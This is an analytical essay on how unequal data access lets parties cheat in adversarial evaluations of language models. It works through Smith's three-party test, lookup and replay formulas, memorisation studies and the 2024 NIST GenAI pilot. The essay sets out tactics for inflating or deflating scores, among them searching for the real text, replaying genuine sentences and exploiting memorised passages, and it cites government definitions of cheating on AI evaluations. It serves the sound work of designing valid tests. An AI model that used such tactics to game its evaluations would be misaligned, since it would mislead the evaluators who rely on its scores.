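# Cheating through unequal data access in adversarial evaluation of language models

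## The three-party evaluation and the question of cheating

In an adversarial evaluation, a system's score depends on what an opponent does. When the system is a language model, the opponent usually writes false text that the model must tell from real text, or picks questions that the model is likely to get wrong. Unlike a fixed list of questions, such a test gets harder as the opponents become more skilled. But the result also depends on what each party knows and can look up, and a party with the wrong kind of access can do well without the skill that the test is meant to measure.

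Noah A. Smith (2012), in *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language*, generalized the false-text version of the test and raised the problem of data access in three sentences near the end. Smith, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted a better way to test models that learn the structure of language from raw text, without worked examples from linguists.

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) belongs to a separate literature on the hard-question version. In its tests, the adversary adds a misleading sentence to a passage, and the system has to answer a question about that passage. One system's score fell from 75.8 to 34.8 out of 100. The paper distinguishes this setup from contests between a generator of fakes and a discriminator, for which it cites Smith. Both versions fit the definition above, and unequal access can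 make either go wrong, but the mechanism is easier to see in the false-text version.

### What Smith wanted to replace

In 2012, researchers mostly tested language models by comparing their output with human annotations. A linguist would mark the parts of speech or grammatical structure of some sentences, and a model did well if it reproduced the marks. Smith granted that this is convenient, since anyone can reuse the annotations indefinitely, but he listed four drawbacks. Long reuse may lead a whole field to fit the quirks of one dataset. The method also requires linguists to understand a phenomenon well enough to annotate it, which is an odd requirement for testing models that are supposed to discover structure for themselves. Models built on different theories of grammar produce different kinds of output, so no single set of annotations can rank them. Finally, annotators have limited time,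 training and money, so a model that matches them has only reproduced what certain people did under certain conditions.

The main alternative was perplexity, which measures how little probability a model gave to text it had not seen before. If a model assigns the probability $p(x_n)$ to each of $N$ test sentences, its perplexity is

$$2^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_n)}$$

and lower is better. Speech-recognition researchers had mostly dropped the measure in the 1990s, after finding that improvements in perplexity did not go along with fewer misrecognised words. Smith added some difficulties of principle. Only a model that defines probabilities has a perplexity at all. Two models are comparable only if they spread their probability over exactly the same set of possible events, which in practice means agreeing on a vocabulary beforehand. A single test sentence with probability zero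 makes the perplexity infinite, however good the model is on everything else.

Perplexity has since become the standard metric for language models, and recent work supports these complaints. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. They proved that if a transformer of a common type confidently copies ever longer stretches of one sequence of bits, it must miscopy other sequences at almost the same perplexity. Researchers usually address the vocabulary problem by dividing a model's total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens, the fragments into which a tokenizer cuts it. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) found that this only partly works, because untrained models still get different scores if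 their vocabularies differ in size. They also compared 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents with different tokenizers. On four benchmarks, the correlation between loss per byte and the benchmark score ranged from +0.02 to −0.30, so loss per byte accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in scores on any of them.

### One round of the test

Smith proposed replacing the probability calculation with a choice between two pieces of text, one real and one false. Any method of choosing is allowed, so models with different vocabularies and theories, or with no theory, can all take part. Smith gave the three parties in the evaluation human names. "Claude" is named after Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and is unrelated to Anthropic's model.

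| Party | Smith's name | Task | Wants the score S to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | John, after the corpus linguist John Sinclair | choose real text that shows something of interest about language | high |
| Corrupter | Zellig, after the linguist Zellig Harris | make false text that passes for real | low |
| Distinguisher | Claude | pick out the false text | high |

In an invented round, the data supplier chooses a real sentence *x* from a travel diary: "The ferry was late, so we ate our sandwiches on the pier." The supplier may attach context *m*, in this case the heading of the diary entry, "Stuck at the harbour until three". The corrupter receives *x*, along with *m* if there is any, and has to write a false sentence *y* that looks like real text and suits the context. It changes one word: "The ferry was early, so we ate our sandwiches on the pier." The organisers shuffle the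 two sentences and pass them to the distinguisher, which makes a guess *z* about which one is false.

Both sentences are grammatical, so the distinguisher needs some idea of why people end up eating on piers to choose between them. Seeing the heading, *m*, makes the choice easier, and Smith left it to the organisers whether to show it. Their decision can change what the test measures. Suppose the corrupter is a translation program, *m* is a French sentence, *x* is a human translation of it and *y* is the program's. The distinguisher can judge whether the translation is right if it sees the French, but otherwise it can judge only whether the English is fluent.

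New text arrives at fixed intervals of length *t*, and each party must finish its work within the interval. The distinguisher runs one step behind, judging the previous pair while the corrupter prepares the next. If the distinguisher misses the deadline, the organisers enter a random guess for it. For a corrupter that misses the deadline, Smith suggested setting *y* equal to *x*, which gives the distinguisher a free point.

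After *N* rounds the score is the share in which the distinguisher found the false text:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{z_n = y_n\}$$

Each term in the sum is 1 when the guess $z_n$ is the false text $y_n$, and 0 otherwise. A distinguisher that is right in 700 rounds out of 1,000 has S = 0.7, and blind guessing gives about 0.5.

The paper is slightly inconsistent here. Smith remarks early on that a corrupter which copies *x* would hold every distinguisher to 50%. Under his formula, however, a copy makes both candidates identical to *y*, so any guess counts as correct, which is why his default for a missed deadline amounts to a free point. The 50% figure would hold if the organisers scored the position of the guess and ignored its wording. Under the formula, a corrupter gains nothing by returning *x* itself, but this conclusion does not extend to submitting a different genuine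 sentence.

### What a score compares

The score S depends on all three parties. A corrupter that strings random letters together will give almost any distinguisher a high score, while one that only swaps common words for others of the same kind may leave every distinguisher at 0.5. To evaluate one party, the organisers have to change that party alone and hold the other two fixed. Although Claude and Zellig are opponents, Smith compares each of them only with a rival in the same role. Claude and the rival distinguisher, Chloe, face the same data and the same corrupter, and the higher S wins. Between Zellig and the rival corrupter, Zelda, the lower S wins. John's rival is Jennifer, and the higher S wins again because the better supplier is the one whose data make the corrupter's work harder.

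A good score therefore holds only as long as the opponents stay the same. Smith compared this to cryptography, where an encryption scheme counts as secure until somebody breaks it. Similarly, a corrupter is considered good only while the best available distinguishers do no better than chance against it. His remedy was to use many opponents, because a distinguisher that beats its rival across a wide range of corrupters and suppliers probably didn't just get lucky with its opponents.

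Even then, S may not track what people care about. The researcher Dan Bikel raised this worry with Smith, who agreed that a field could focus on S and lose sight of language. An early experiment gives the worry some support. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, Kannan and Vinyals (2017) trained a discriminator to tell human email replies from those of a model built like the one behind Google's Smart Reply feature. The discriminator was right 62.5% of the time, but it relied heavily on length, favouring longer replies even when they made little sense. Kannan and Vinyals had no evidence that human readers would prefer a model that fooled it more often.

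Smith also allowed for practice. He called a round "transparent" for a party that can see what the other parties did in it. In a transparent round, the distinguisher sees which text was real and which was false, the corrupter sees how the distinguisher guessed, and the supplier sees both the false text and the guess. The organisers fix a schedule in advance: no practice, a set number of transparent rounds, a set number of rounds with the labels hidden, or transparent rounds followed by hidden ones. Smith thought giving everybody transparent rounds would be entertaining but would begin to spoil the test as a controlled comparison of systems.

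Training a system against one adversary can teach it little beyond how to handle that adversary. In the reading-comprehension paper, researchers retrained a system on their adversary's misleading sentences, and its score against that adversary rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then changed the adversary slightly, moving the added sentence from the end of the passage to the beginning and using different false answers. The retrained system scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the version without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the false answers it had seen before.

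Finally, Smith assumed for clarity that the parties do not collude, though he added that collusion between two parties might make a harder and more interesting test for the third. The assumption matters for more than clarity, because the supplier and the distinguisher both want S to be high, and a supplier who secretly passed *x* to the distinguisher would help them both.

### The passage on cheating

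One of the open questions at the end of the paper is whether it is possible to cheat. Smith answers that valid results may depend on limiting the resources of some performers. He gives an example that is easy to misread because of its "not". He believes cheating is possible when the data supplier "does not have access to external data sources unavailable to Zellig and Claude".

The supplier should have text that neither the corrupter nor the distinguisher can access. This private data protects against cheating, which becomes a problem when the supplier has none. A quick reader may take the sentence to mean the opposite, because private data sounds like an unfair advantage.

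The diary example shows why. Suppose the diary is on the public web and the distinguisher may use a search engine. It searches for both sentences, finds the one with "late" in it, and calls the other one false. It could get nearly every round right this way without knowing how ferries and sandwiches are related. The corrupter already has *x*, but it can use the web to find another genuine diary sentence and submit it as though it had made it up. If the distinguisher cannot search, this pulls it towards 0.5. If instead the diary is in a drawer and only the supplier has read it, the distinguisher's search finds nothing, and it has to rely on what it knows about language and the world.

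Smith offered a belief, without a proof, calculation or list of rules. The closest he came to a rule was asking, elsewhere in the paper, that anyone who enters a system explain what resources went into it and how, but he set no limits on those resources. He also said only that cheating is possible when the supplier has no private source, not that a private source makes it impossible. One of his own remarks suggests that cheating would still be possible. He noted that a corrupter that picks sentences from a corpus closely resembling the supplier's will keep any distinguisher at 50%, and such a corpus need not contain *x*.

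"Unavailable to Zellig and Claude" has to mean unavailable to each of them, since a distinguisher that can find the text will exploit it whether or not the corrupter can. A private source protects the supplier only if the test text comes from it, so a locked archive doesn't help a supplier who sets the test from yesterday's newspapers. The supplier does not need more data overall than the others, and a drawer of unread diaries is enough even against opponents who can search the whole web.

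Smith did not define cheating, and two government bodies have since done so in different ways. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards institute NIST, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines it as taking a shortcut that lies outside the scope of the task or that the rules forbid. Neither definition requires bad intent, and NIST states that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intention rather than the model's.

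Smith's case calls for the definition based on validity. His framework has no rule against search engines, so a distinguisher that looks up the diary breaks no rule, but its score is still worthless. Cheating here therefore means raising a score by means other than the ability the designers want to measure, whether or not anyone intends it. (A corrupter does better when S is low, so for a corrupter "raising a score" means lowering S.) A distinguisher that recognises the sentence because its training data included the diary is also cheating, even if its engineers did not know. Whether something counts as cheating can depend on the aim of the evaluation. The email discriminator that relied on length was doing its job if the aim was to catch that particular model's replies, but was arguably cheating if the aim was to test an understanding of conversation.

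### Three inequalities

"Unequal access" can refer to three relations, but Smith's passage is only about the one between tester and tested. The supplier sets the test that the other two parties take, so it must have something they lack.

Inequality between opponents is a separate issue. The corrupter may have studied the distinguisher's past guesses while the distinguisher has never seen the corrupter's work, or two of the parties may share a background that the third does not. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a recent version of the Turing test in which an interrogator chats with a person and a language model at the same time and then says which is the person. In Smith's terms, the interrogator is the distinguisher, the model is the corrupter, and the person supplies the real text. Interrogators took GPT-4.5, instructed to play a human character, for the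 person 73% of the time, which puts S at about 0.27, well below chance. The university's own students did slightly better than participants recruited online, possibly because they could ask one another about campus life. Such shared knowledge makes the model's task harder, but it hardly invalidates the test, because people use local knowledge to recognise each other. The result then applies only to interrogators and witnesses who have something in common.

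Rivals for the same role may also have unequal access. If Claude has had a thousand transparent rounds and Chloe none, each score may fairly measure what that system can do with its preparation. But the ranking mixes skill with access, and the two scores don't show how much of the gap comes from each. Loopholes have a similar effect. NIST points out that they effectively penalise models that keep more closely to the intent of the instructions.

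Of these inequalities, only the one between tester and tested can be necessary for a valid test. No test needs one rival to have more practice than another, or one opponent to know more than the other, so organisers can either remove those differences or leave them in place and report them. Giving everyone the same data makes rivals easier to compare, but including the supplier in that rule ruins the test, because the parties sitting it can then get the answers.

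## Why the data supplier must hold text the others lack

A short calculation supports Smith's belief about cheating. It isn't in his paper, though it needs only his three parties and his score S.

### Looking up the real text

Suppose the supplier takes its test sentences from a source that is partly public. The distinguisher has an external store, meaning any text it can consult beyond what the test gives it, such as a folder of documents or the whole web through a search engine. The store contains a share *q* of the real sentences in the test. In each round the distinguisher searches the store for both candidates. If it finds one, it calls the other false. If it finds neither, it judges by the language alone and picks correctly with probability *a*.

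Assume for now that the store never contains the corrupter's false sentences. Every successful search then gives the right answer, so over many rounds

$$S = q + (1-q)\,a$$

With *q* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so a distinguisher that does no better than chance when judging the language itself still gets 80% of rounds right.

The score doesn't show how much of a distinguisher's success comes from skill and how much from its store. A distinguisher with *a* = 0.8 and no store scores 0.8, and so does one with *a* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.2. The organisers could recover the skill by calculating *a* = (S − *q*)/(1 − *q*), but they seldom know *q*, which depends on what each team has collected and, if a system can browse during the test, on what it finds.

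If the test text comes from a source only the supplier has, *q* is 0 and S equals *a*. The private source in Smith's sentence serves this purpose, but it also means that only the supplier has the answers, which gives the supplier its own chance to cheat.

The assumption about false sentences often fails, because a corrupter's old output can end up on the web like anything else. Say the store holds a share *f* of the false sentences, without labels, and that its holding the false sentence in a round has nothing to do with its holding the real one. A distinguisher that finds only the false sentence now gets the round wrong, and one that finds both or neither falls back on its skill:

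$$S = q(1-f) + \big[\,qf + (1-q)(1-f)\,\big]\,a$$

With *q* = 0.6, *f* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.5, polluting the store lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.7, which is still well above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

False text in a store helps the distinguisher if the store labels it as false. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed that the company behind a language model log everything the model writes, then check a suspicious text by searching the log for something with the same meaning. With a log of 15 million outputs, this method caught 97.3% of reworded model texts in a test on books and 80.4% in a test on Wikipedia, while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts.

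Sadasivan and colleagues had argued that even the best possible detector must fall to chance as machine text approaches human quality. Krishna and colleagues replied, correctly, that the proof doesn't apply to their detector, because it searches a log and the quality of the text doesn't affect the search. This helps anyone who wants to catch machine text, but it is a serious problem for Smith's purpose. A distinguisher with such a log would keep scoring highly against a corrupter that wrote perfectly, so the score would not measure either system's grasp of language.

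### Replaying genuine text

Lookup gives the corrupter nothing, since it already has *x*. Its own trick, called replay here, is to submit another genuine sentence from the same source. If it does so in a share *r* of rounds, and the distinguisher cannot tell one genuine sentence from another, the distinguisher is right in half of those rounds by luck:

$$S = \frac{r}{2} + (1-r)\,a$$

Against a distinguisher with *a* = 0.8, a corrupter that replays in half the rounds lowers S to 0.65. If it replays in every round, S falls to 0.5, which would normally indicate an excellent imitator of human writing.

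Replay helps only when the judge's accuracy, *a*, is above 0.5. In the UC San Diego experiment, human interrogators facing GPT-4.5 had an accuracy of about 0.27, and replaying genuine human replies would have raised it towards 0.5.

One might hope that the two kinds of cheating cancel out when both opponents hold the whole source. They don't. The distinguisher's search now finds both sentences in every replayed round, and it is back to guessing. A partial store is no better, because the distinguisher is as likely to find only the replayed sentence as only the supplier's. Lookup is therefore worthless in replayed rounds and works as before in the others:

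$$S = \frac{r}{2} + (1-r)\big[\,q + (1-q)\,a\,\big]$$

When *q* = 1, this comes to 1 − *r*/2. The distinguisher would get every round right against an honest corrupter, but a corrupter that always replays lowers its accuracy to 0.5. Any two systems with the same access would produce that 0.5, so it doesn't measure how good either one is.

A corrupter with access to the contents of the distinguisher's store can do better still by replaying only sentences that the distinguisher is sure to find. The distinguisher then guesses at random when its store also holds the supplier's sentence, and otherwise picks the wrong one, so S = *q*/2. The store that gave S = 0.8 in the first example now gives 0.3, at least until the distinguisher detects this and stops searching.

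### How context exposes a replay

The context *m* can reveal that a sentence was replayed. In the diary example the heading was "Stuck at the harbour until three". If the corrupter answers the sentence about the late ferry with another true one from the same diary, such as "My sister won the sack race", a distinguisher that sees the heading has good reason to reject it. Let *c* be the distinguisher's accuracy on replayed rounds when it sees the context. The first term of the replay formula changes from *r*/2 to *rc*, and with *r* = 0.5, *a* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.9 the score is 0.85. The corrupter would have done better to write all its own sentences, which would have kept the score at 0.8.

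But *c* depends on how much text the corrupter can choose from. Someone who takes the ferry every week gets stuck at the harbour more than once, so in a long enough diary the corrupter can find a true sentence that suits the heading.

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, tested something close to this. Their systems had to produce the last sentence of a very short story. One system searched the training data for the most similar story and returned its human-written ending. Twenty crowdworkers rated how typical each ending was from 1 to 5, and a simple classifier used the ratings to guess which endings were the stories' original ones.

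The researchers reported twice the classifier's error rate, so 0 means it was always right and 1 means it was only guessing. Replayed endings scored 0.47, which means the classifier was right about 76% of the time. Endings written by a neural network scored 0.15, which means it was right more than 92% of the time. Replayed endings were thus much harder to detect, even though the classifier could see the story. People had written all the replayed endings, so the classifier presumably detected some of them because they fit the story poorly.

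When the fit is good, or there is no context, human judges have no basis for a decision. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that a model that copies sentences from its training data would pass any human test of quality, because the judges don't know what was in that data. In their example, a source produces each sentence in a certain set with equal probability. One program imitates the source perfectly, and another always repeats the same sentence from the set. A judge who sees one output at a time and knows nothing about the programs is equally bad at telling either program's output from the source's.

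HUSE gives the judge more information about the corrupter. The best possible judge provably needs only two numbers for each sentence, its probability in human text and its probability under the system being tested. HUSE estimates the first from the crowdworkers' ratings and takes the second from the system itself. A program that copies assigns almost no probability to real sentences outside its store, so those sentences can be identified as real. Adding the second number lowered the score of the replayed endings from 0.47 to 0.00, and the classifier could separate them perfectly from the true ones.

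HUSE shows that replay is detectable, but it works only on systems that assign probabilities, a requirement Smith had designed his test to remove. The evaluators also have to trust the reported probabilities. A corrupter that secretly replayed sentences while reporting probabilities from an ordinary language model would probably go undetected.

A private source stops the corrupter from replaying the supplier's own text, but the corrupter can still replay text from a similar source. Hashimoto and colleagues include a standard result that limits how accurately a judge can tell two sources apart. Let *d* be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one set of sentences. A judge who sees one sentence at a time can name its source correctly at most (1 + *d*)/2 of the time. Smith's distinguisher sees a sentence from each source and can do a little better,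 but its accuracy can't exceed 0.5 + *d* if the sentences are independent draws. If *d* is 0.1, even an ideal distinguisher has an accuracy between 0.55 and 0.60. Unread diaries are therefore weak protection against a corrupter who has similar published ones, unless the context is specific enough to expose the swap.

### When the weaker rival wins

A store can put competitors in the wrong order as well as make scores hard to interpret. Suppose that, of Smith's two rival distinguishers, Claude is right 70% of the time without help and Chloe 75%, so Chloe is better. If Claude is given a store with 30% of the real sentences, it scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.79 and ranks above Chloe.

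Claude needs less than that. It overtakes Chloe as soon as *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.70 exceeds 0.75, and in general a distinguisher with skill $a_1$ and a store beats a more skilled rival $a_2$ with none when

$$q > \frac{a_2 - a_1}{1 - a_1}$$

Here the threshold is 0.05/0.30, or one sixth. It falls as the rivals get closer in skill. If Chloe's skill were 0.71, Claude would need only one real sentence in thirty. Teams at the top of a ranking tend to be close together, so small differences in access matter most there.

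| Access to the real sentences | Claude (*a* = 0.70) | Chloe (*a* = 0.75) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has a store | 0.70 | 0.75 | Chloe |
| Only Claude has one, *q* = 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.75 | Claude |
| Both have one, *q* = 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.825 | Chloe |
| Both have one, *q* = 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.975 | Chloe, barely |

Equal stores restore the correct ranking but shrink the gaps between scores. The error rate 1 − S equals (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*), so equal stores remove the same fraction, *q*, of every system's errors. When *q* is 0.9, Chloe's five-point lead shrinks to half a point. Over 1,000 rounds, each score also has a standard error of about half a point, so the organisers could easily rank the wrong system first by chance.

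Unequal data access can also reverse the ranking of two corrupters. Suppose the distinguisher's accuracy is 0.8 against Zellig's own fakes and 0.7 against Zelda's. Zelda is the better corrupter, but Zellig will rank higher if it can replay genuine text in more than a third of the rounds, because the distinguisher's accuracy in those rounds falls to 0.5.

### Training memory as a leaky store

Taking away the search engine doesn't bring *q* down to 0 for a language model, because training leaves traces of text in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random strings, which have no general pattern to learn, and estimated that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter.

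For a model with 8 billion parameters, this comes to about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly two thousand times as much. Estimates of the capacity per parameter vary. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) draws a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 in its own small transformers. At any of these values, the model could keep only a small fraction of its training text. Morris and colleagues predict that for most modern models, nobody can reliably tell whether an average document was in the training data.

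The average is misleading for a supplier who uses well-known text, since a famous passage may appear many times in a model's training data. In *DE-COP*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran a test similar to the distinguisher's task. They showed models a passage from a book with three paraphrases written by another model, and asked which was the original. Chance is 25%. On books that were probably in the training data, ChatGPT picked the original 72% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 did so 73% of the time. The same models could seldom continue these passages. Given the first 32 tokens, ChatGPT produced something close to the real continuation 1.4% of the time and Claude 2.1 8% of the time. A distinguisher only has to recognise the real text, so it can benefit even from text it remembers far too poorly to recite.

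The 72% should not all be read as memory, because models can be better than people at spotting a paraphrase. Ten human volunteers scored 34% on the same kind of question, which Duarte and colleagues took as evidence that the models' success must come from training on the books. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) repeated the test with books published after the models' training data ends. GPT-3.5 Turbo found the original 31% of the time, GPT-4o Mini 57% and GPT-4o 78%. Most of that must be skill, *a*, rather than memory, *q*. Duarte and colleagues also compared the same model's scores on older and newer books, which is more informative than comparing models with people.

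On that comparison, GPT-4o seemed to recognise older books, including chapters behind a paywall. If one picks an older and a newer book at random, GPT-4o has a 0.82 chance of scoring higher on the older book's paywalled text, where 0.5 would mean no recognition. The evidence is weak because the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96 and only five of the books were newer. Tim O'Reilly, one of the three researchers, also runs the company that publishes the books.

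The study still gives suppliers two reasons to doubt that their text is private. Rosenblat and colleagues found that every book in the study was also in LibGen, a pirate library, so the paywall had not kept the text out of reach. Two of the five "new" books had also been partly available as early-release drafts before the training data ended. One of them, with a publication date in March 2024, had been on the publisher's platform since July 2023.

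Memory also produces errors that a search engine wouldn't. If the corrupter changes one word in a famous sentence, the false version may seem familiar too. The formula for a polluted store covers this case, with *q* as the chance that the real sentence seems familiar and *f* as the chance that the false one does. With *q* = 0.3, *f* = 0.2 and an accuracy without familiarity of *a* = 0.7, a distinguisher that relies on familiarity scores 0.67, slightly below the 0.70 it would get by ignoring it. The score drops because, when only one sentence seems familiar, it is the real one just 63% of the time.

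If the supplier reworded public text, a search for the exact sentence would fail, but a search by meaning, of the kind Krishna and colleagues used, would still return the original diary entry, which has the ferry running late. Rewording by a program would also damage the test by making the supposedly real text machine-written. GPT-4o's 78% on unseen books suggests that a good distinguisher would notice.

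### How cryptographers state access in advance

Smith compared his test to a game that cryptographers use to define secure encryption, and that game deals with access much more carefully than he did. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998) set it out in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, the paper he cites. An adversary chooses two messages of equal length. The other side picks one at random, encrypts it and hands over the result, called the challenge. The adversary has to say which message it contains. Its advantage is

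$$2 \cdot \Pr[\text{correct}] - 1$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for certainty. The scheme is secure if no adversary with a realistic amount of computing time gets an advantage that is more than negligible.

In Smith's notation, the advantage is 2S − 1. Lookup in a store gives a distinguisher with no skill an advantage of exactly *q*, and replay from a store multiplies a skilled distinguisher's advantage by 1 − *r*.

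The game comes in three versions, which differ only in what the adversary may use. In the weakest, the adversary has the public key and can encrypt whatever it likes. In the next, it can also use a decryption service, but only before it receives the challenge. In the strongest, it can keep using the service afterwards on anything except the challenge. Bellare and colleagues show that a scheme can be secure in one version and fail in a stronger one, so a claim of security means little unless we know which version it refers to. The same is true of S. Smith referred to the chosen-ciphertext attack, the term for the versions with a decryption service, but the game he described leaves out that service, the part of the definition that would have dealt with his worry about cheating.

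An evaluation could copy the strongest version and let the distinguisher search for anything except the test sentences. Bellare and colleagues admit that their own rule looks artificial, since it lets the adversary decrypt anything except the one ciphertext she cares about. The rule works in cryptography because the referee can check whether a query is identical to the challenge, and because a scheme that meets the definition must withstand every other query, including one that differs from the challenge by a single bit. Diaries have no such protection, so a distinguisher that obeys the rule and searches only for "sandwiches on the pier" will still find the full sentence. It is safer to keep the test sentences out of any data the distinguisher can search.

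In public-key cryptography, the adversary knows the encryption method and the public key, and lacks only the private key and the random choice between the messages. An evaluation can likewise disclose its rules, its scoring and even the systems taking part, as long as the supplier keeps the test text secret.

### Is looking things up an ability?

One could argue that a distinguisher with a good store of text is simply a good distinguisher, and that a score of 0.8 is legitimate regardless of how the distinguisher achieved it. Professional forgery experts use archives too, and nobody objects.

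Whether this is right depends on what the score is supposed to support. Smith wanted to know which models capture the structure of language. A list of diary sentences captures none of it, and a distinguisher that gets 0.8 from such a list has given no evidence that it would do better than chance on a new diary. A company that wants to catch its own model's output is asking about a whole system, data included. The log that Krishna and colleagues propose is part of that system, and to exclude it from the test would be perverse. (A contest between that company and outsiders who have no log would still mostly measure who has the log.)

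The objection is weaker than it looks even for whole systems, because *q* depends on the test text as much as on the system. Suppose a school buys a detector that scored 0.8 on published essays, with *q* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5. Its pupils' essays are not on the web, so *q* is now 0 and the detector's score falls to 0.5, the same as guessing. The score of a system with a store carries over only where the store covers about as much of the text as it did in the test.

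Training memory is harder to classify, since nobody can detach it from the model and much of what a model retains is the knowledge the test is meant to measure. Morris and colleagues separate memorisation from generalisation by counting a text as memorised only to the extent that the model can compress it further than a good general model could. Knowing that a late ferry leaves people waiting on piers counts as generalisation because it helps predict many sentences, while knowing that this particular diarist wrote "late" counts as memorisation because it helps predict only one.

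To apply the same idea without looking inside the system, a supplier needs text that the others have never seen. It runs the test once with public text and once with private text of the same kind. If a distinguisher gets 0.79 on the public set and 0.70 on the private one, its skill is about 0.70, and the lookup formula gives *q* = (0.79 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.3. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the two sets match, because a harder private set would also lower the score.

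## Contests between text generators and detectors

In 2024 NIST began a public contest much like the one Smith had proposed. Outside teams built generators, which played the corrupter's role, and detectors, which played the distinguisher's. NIST was the data supplier. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

### How the pilot worked

Each generator received a topic and about 25 news articles, and had to write a summary of at most 250 words that answered a question about the topic. NIST mixed the machine summaries with human summaries of the same articles and sent them all to the detector teams, without the articles. Each detector scored every summary from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning that a machine was more likely to have written it.

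NIST had 172 registrants, but only six teams entered generators and 11 entered detectors, with four teams entering both. NIST counted 48 generator submissions and 348 detector submissions, including one of its own. The generators and detectors took turns. NIST made the machine summaries for the first test set itself, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The generators then supplied texts for the second set, and those still in the contest supplied more for the third.

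| | Test set 1 | Test set 2 | Test set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 10 | 25 | 45 |
| Human summaries | 40 | 100 | 180 |
| Machine summaries made by NIST | 64 | 160 | 288 |
| Machine summaries from competing teams | 0 | 270 | 1,215 |
| All summaries | 104 | 530 | 1,683 |
| Competing detector teams | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Detector submissions | 50 | 137 | 161 |

NIST's design differs from Smith's in three ways. Smith's corrupter alters a real text, whereas NIST's generators saw only the source articles and wrote from scratch. NIST's detectors scored texts one at a time, while Smith's distinguisher chooses between two. NIST also withheld the context from its detectors, so they had no articles to check a summary against.

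Most detectors had no access to the articles being summarized. The four teams that also built generators had received the articles to build them, and two of those teams were still entering detectors in the last round. They could have checked summaries for details that appear in none of the articles, which teams with only a detector could not do. Iyer and colleagues don't discuss this difference, and nothing suggests that anyone exploited it.

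### What the scores mean

NIST's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of machine texts a detector catches against the share of human texts it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging a text varies. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine summary a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

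The AUC is therefore closely related to Smith's S. If NIST had presented its texts in random pairs, one written by a human and one by a machine, and each detector had called the higher-scoring text false, each detector's expected S would have equalled its AUC.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that gives every human text 0.01 and every machine text 0.02 has a perfect AUC, but a teacher who read those scores as probabilities would conclude that people wrote all the texts. NIST therefore also reported the Brier score, the average squared difference between a detector's score and the correct value, separately for human and machine texts. A Brier score of zero is best, and a detector that always gives 0.5 gets 0.25.

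In the first round, detector submissions had AUCs from 0.34 to 1.00 on the summaries that NIST made with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The difference in AUC between GPT-3.5's summaries and GPT-4's was not statistically significant. In the last round, AUCs for individual pairings of generator and detector ranged from 0.008 to 1.00.

Iyer and colleagues list the 0.008 among the generators' successes, because the detector gave that generator's summaries lower scores than nearly all the human ones. But a detector that ranks the two kinds of text in the wrong order 99% of the time has still separated them almost perfectly. Reversing its answers would have produced an excellent detector for that generator. The summaries must have differed from human writing in some obvious way, which the detector scored as a sign of human writing. Smith's rule that a lower S is better for the corrupter has the same flaw.

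Iyer and colleagues concluded that detectors remained reasonably effective and improved from round to round, although some generators deceived most detectors and some detectors caught almost every generator. In *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results*, Lee and Iyer (2025) warned that the figures were only descriptive and would not automatically carry over to real uses. That caution fits the pilot's purpose, which NIST (2024) described in a June 2024 Q&A as mainly to test the machinery for running such contests, and only secondarily to take a first look at how good the systems were.

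### Where the human summaries probably came from

Whether lookup could have affected these scores depends on who else had the 180 human summaries. Iyer and colleagues write that the source articles came from the website of the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of contests in automatic summarisation that NIST started in 2001. They do not name a year, but the details suggest it was 2007.

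According to NIST's *DUC 2007 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures*, the main task had 45 topics, with 25 articles for each and a 250-word limit on summaries. Four NIST assessors each wrote a summary for every topic. The 2024 pilot had the same number of topics, the same number of articles and human summaries per topic, and the same word limit. Much of the wording also matches, including the sentence "No bonus will be given for creating a shorter summary."

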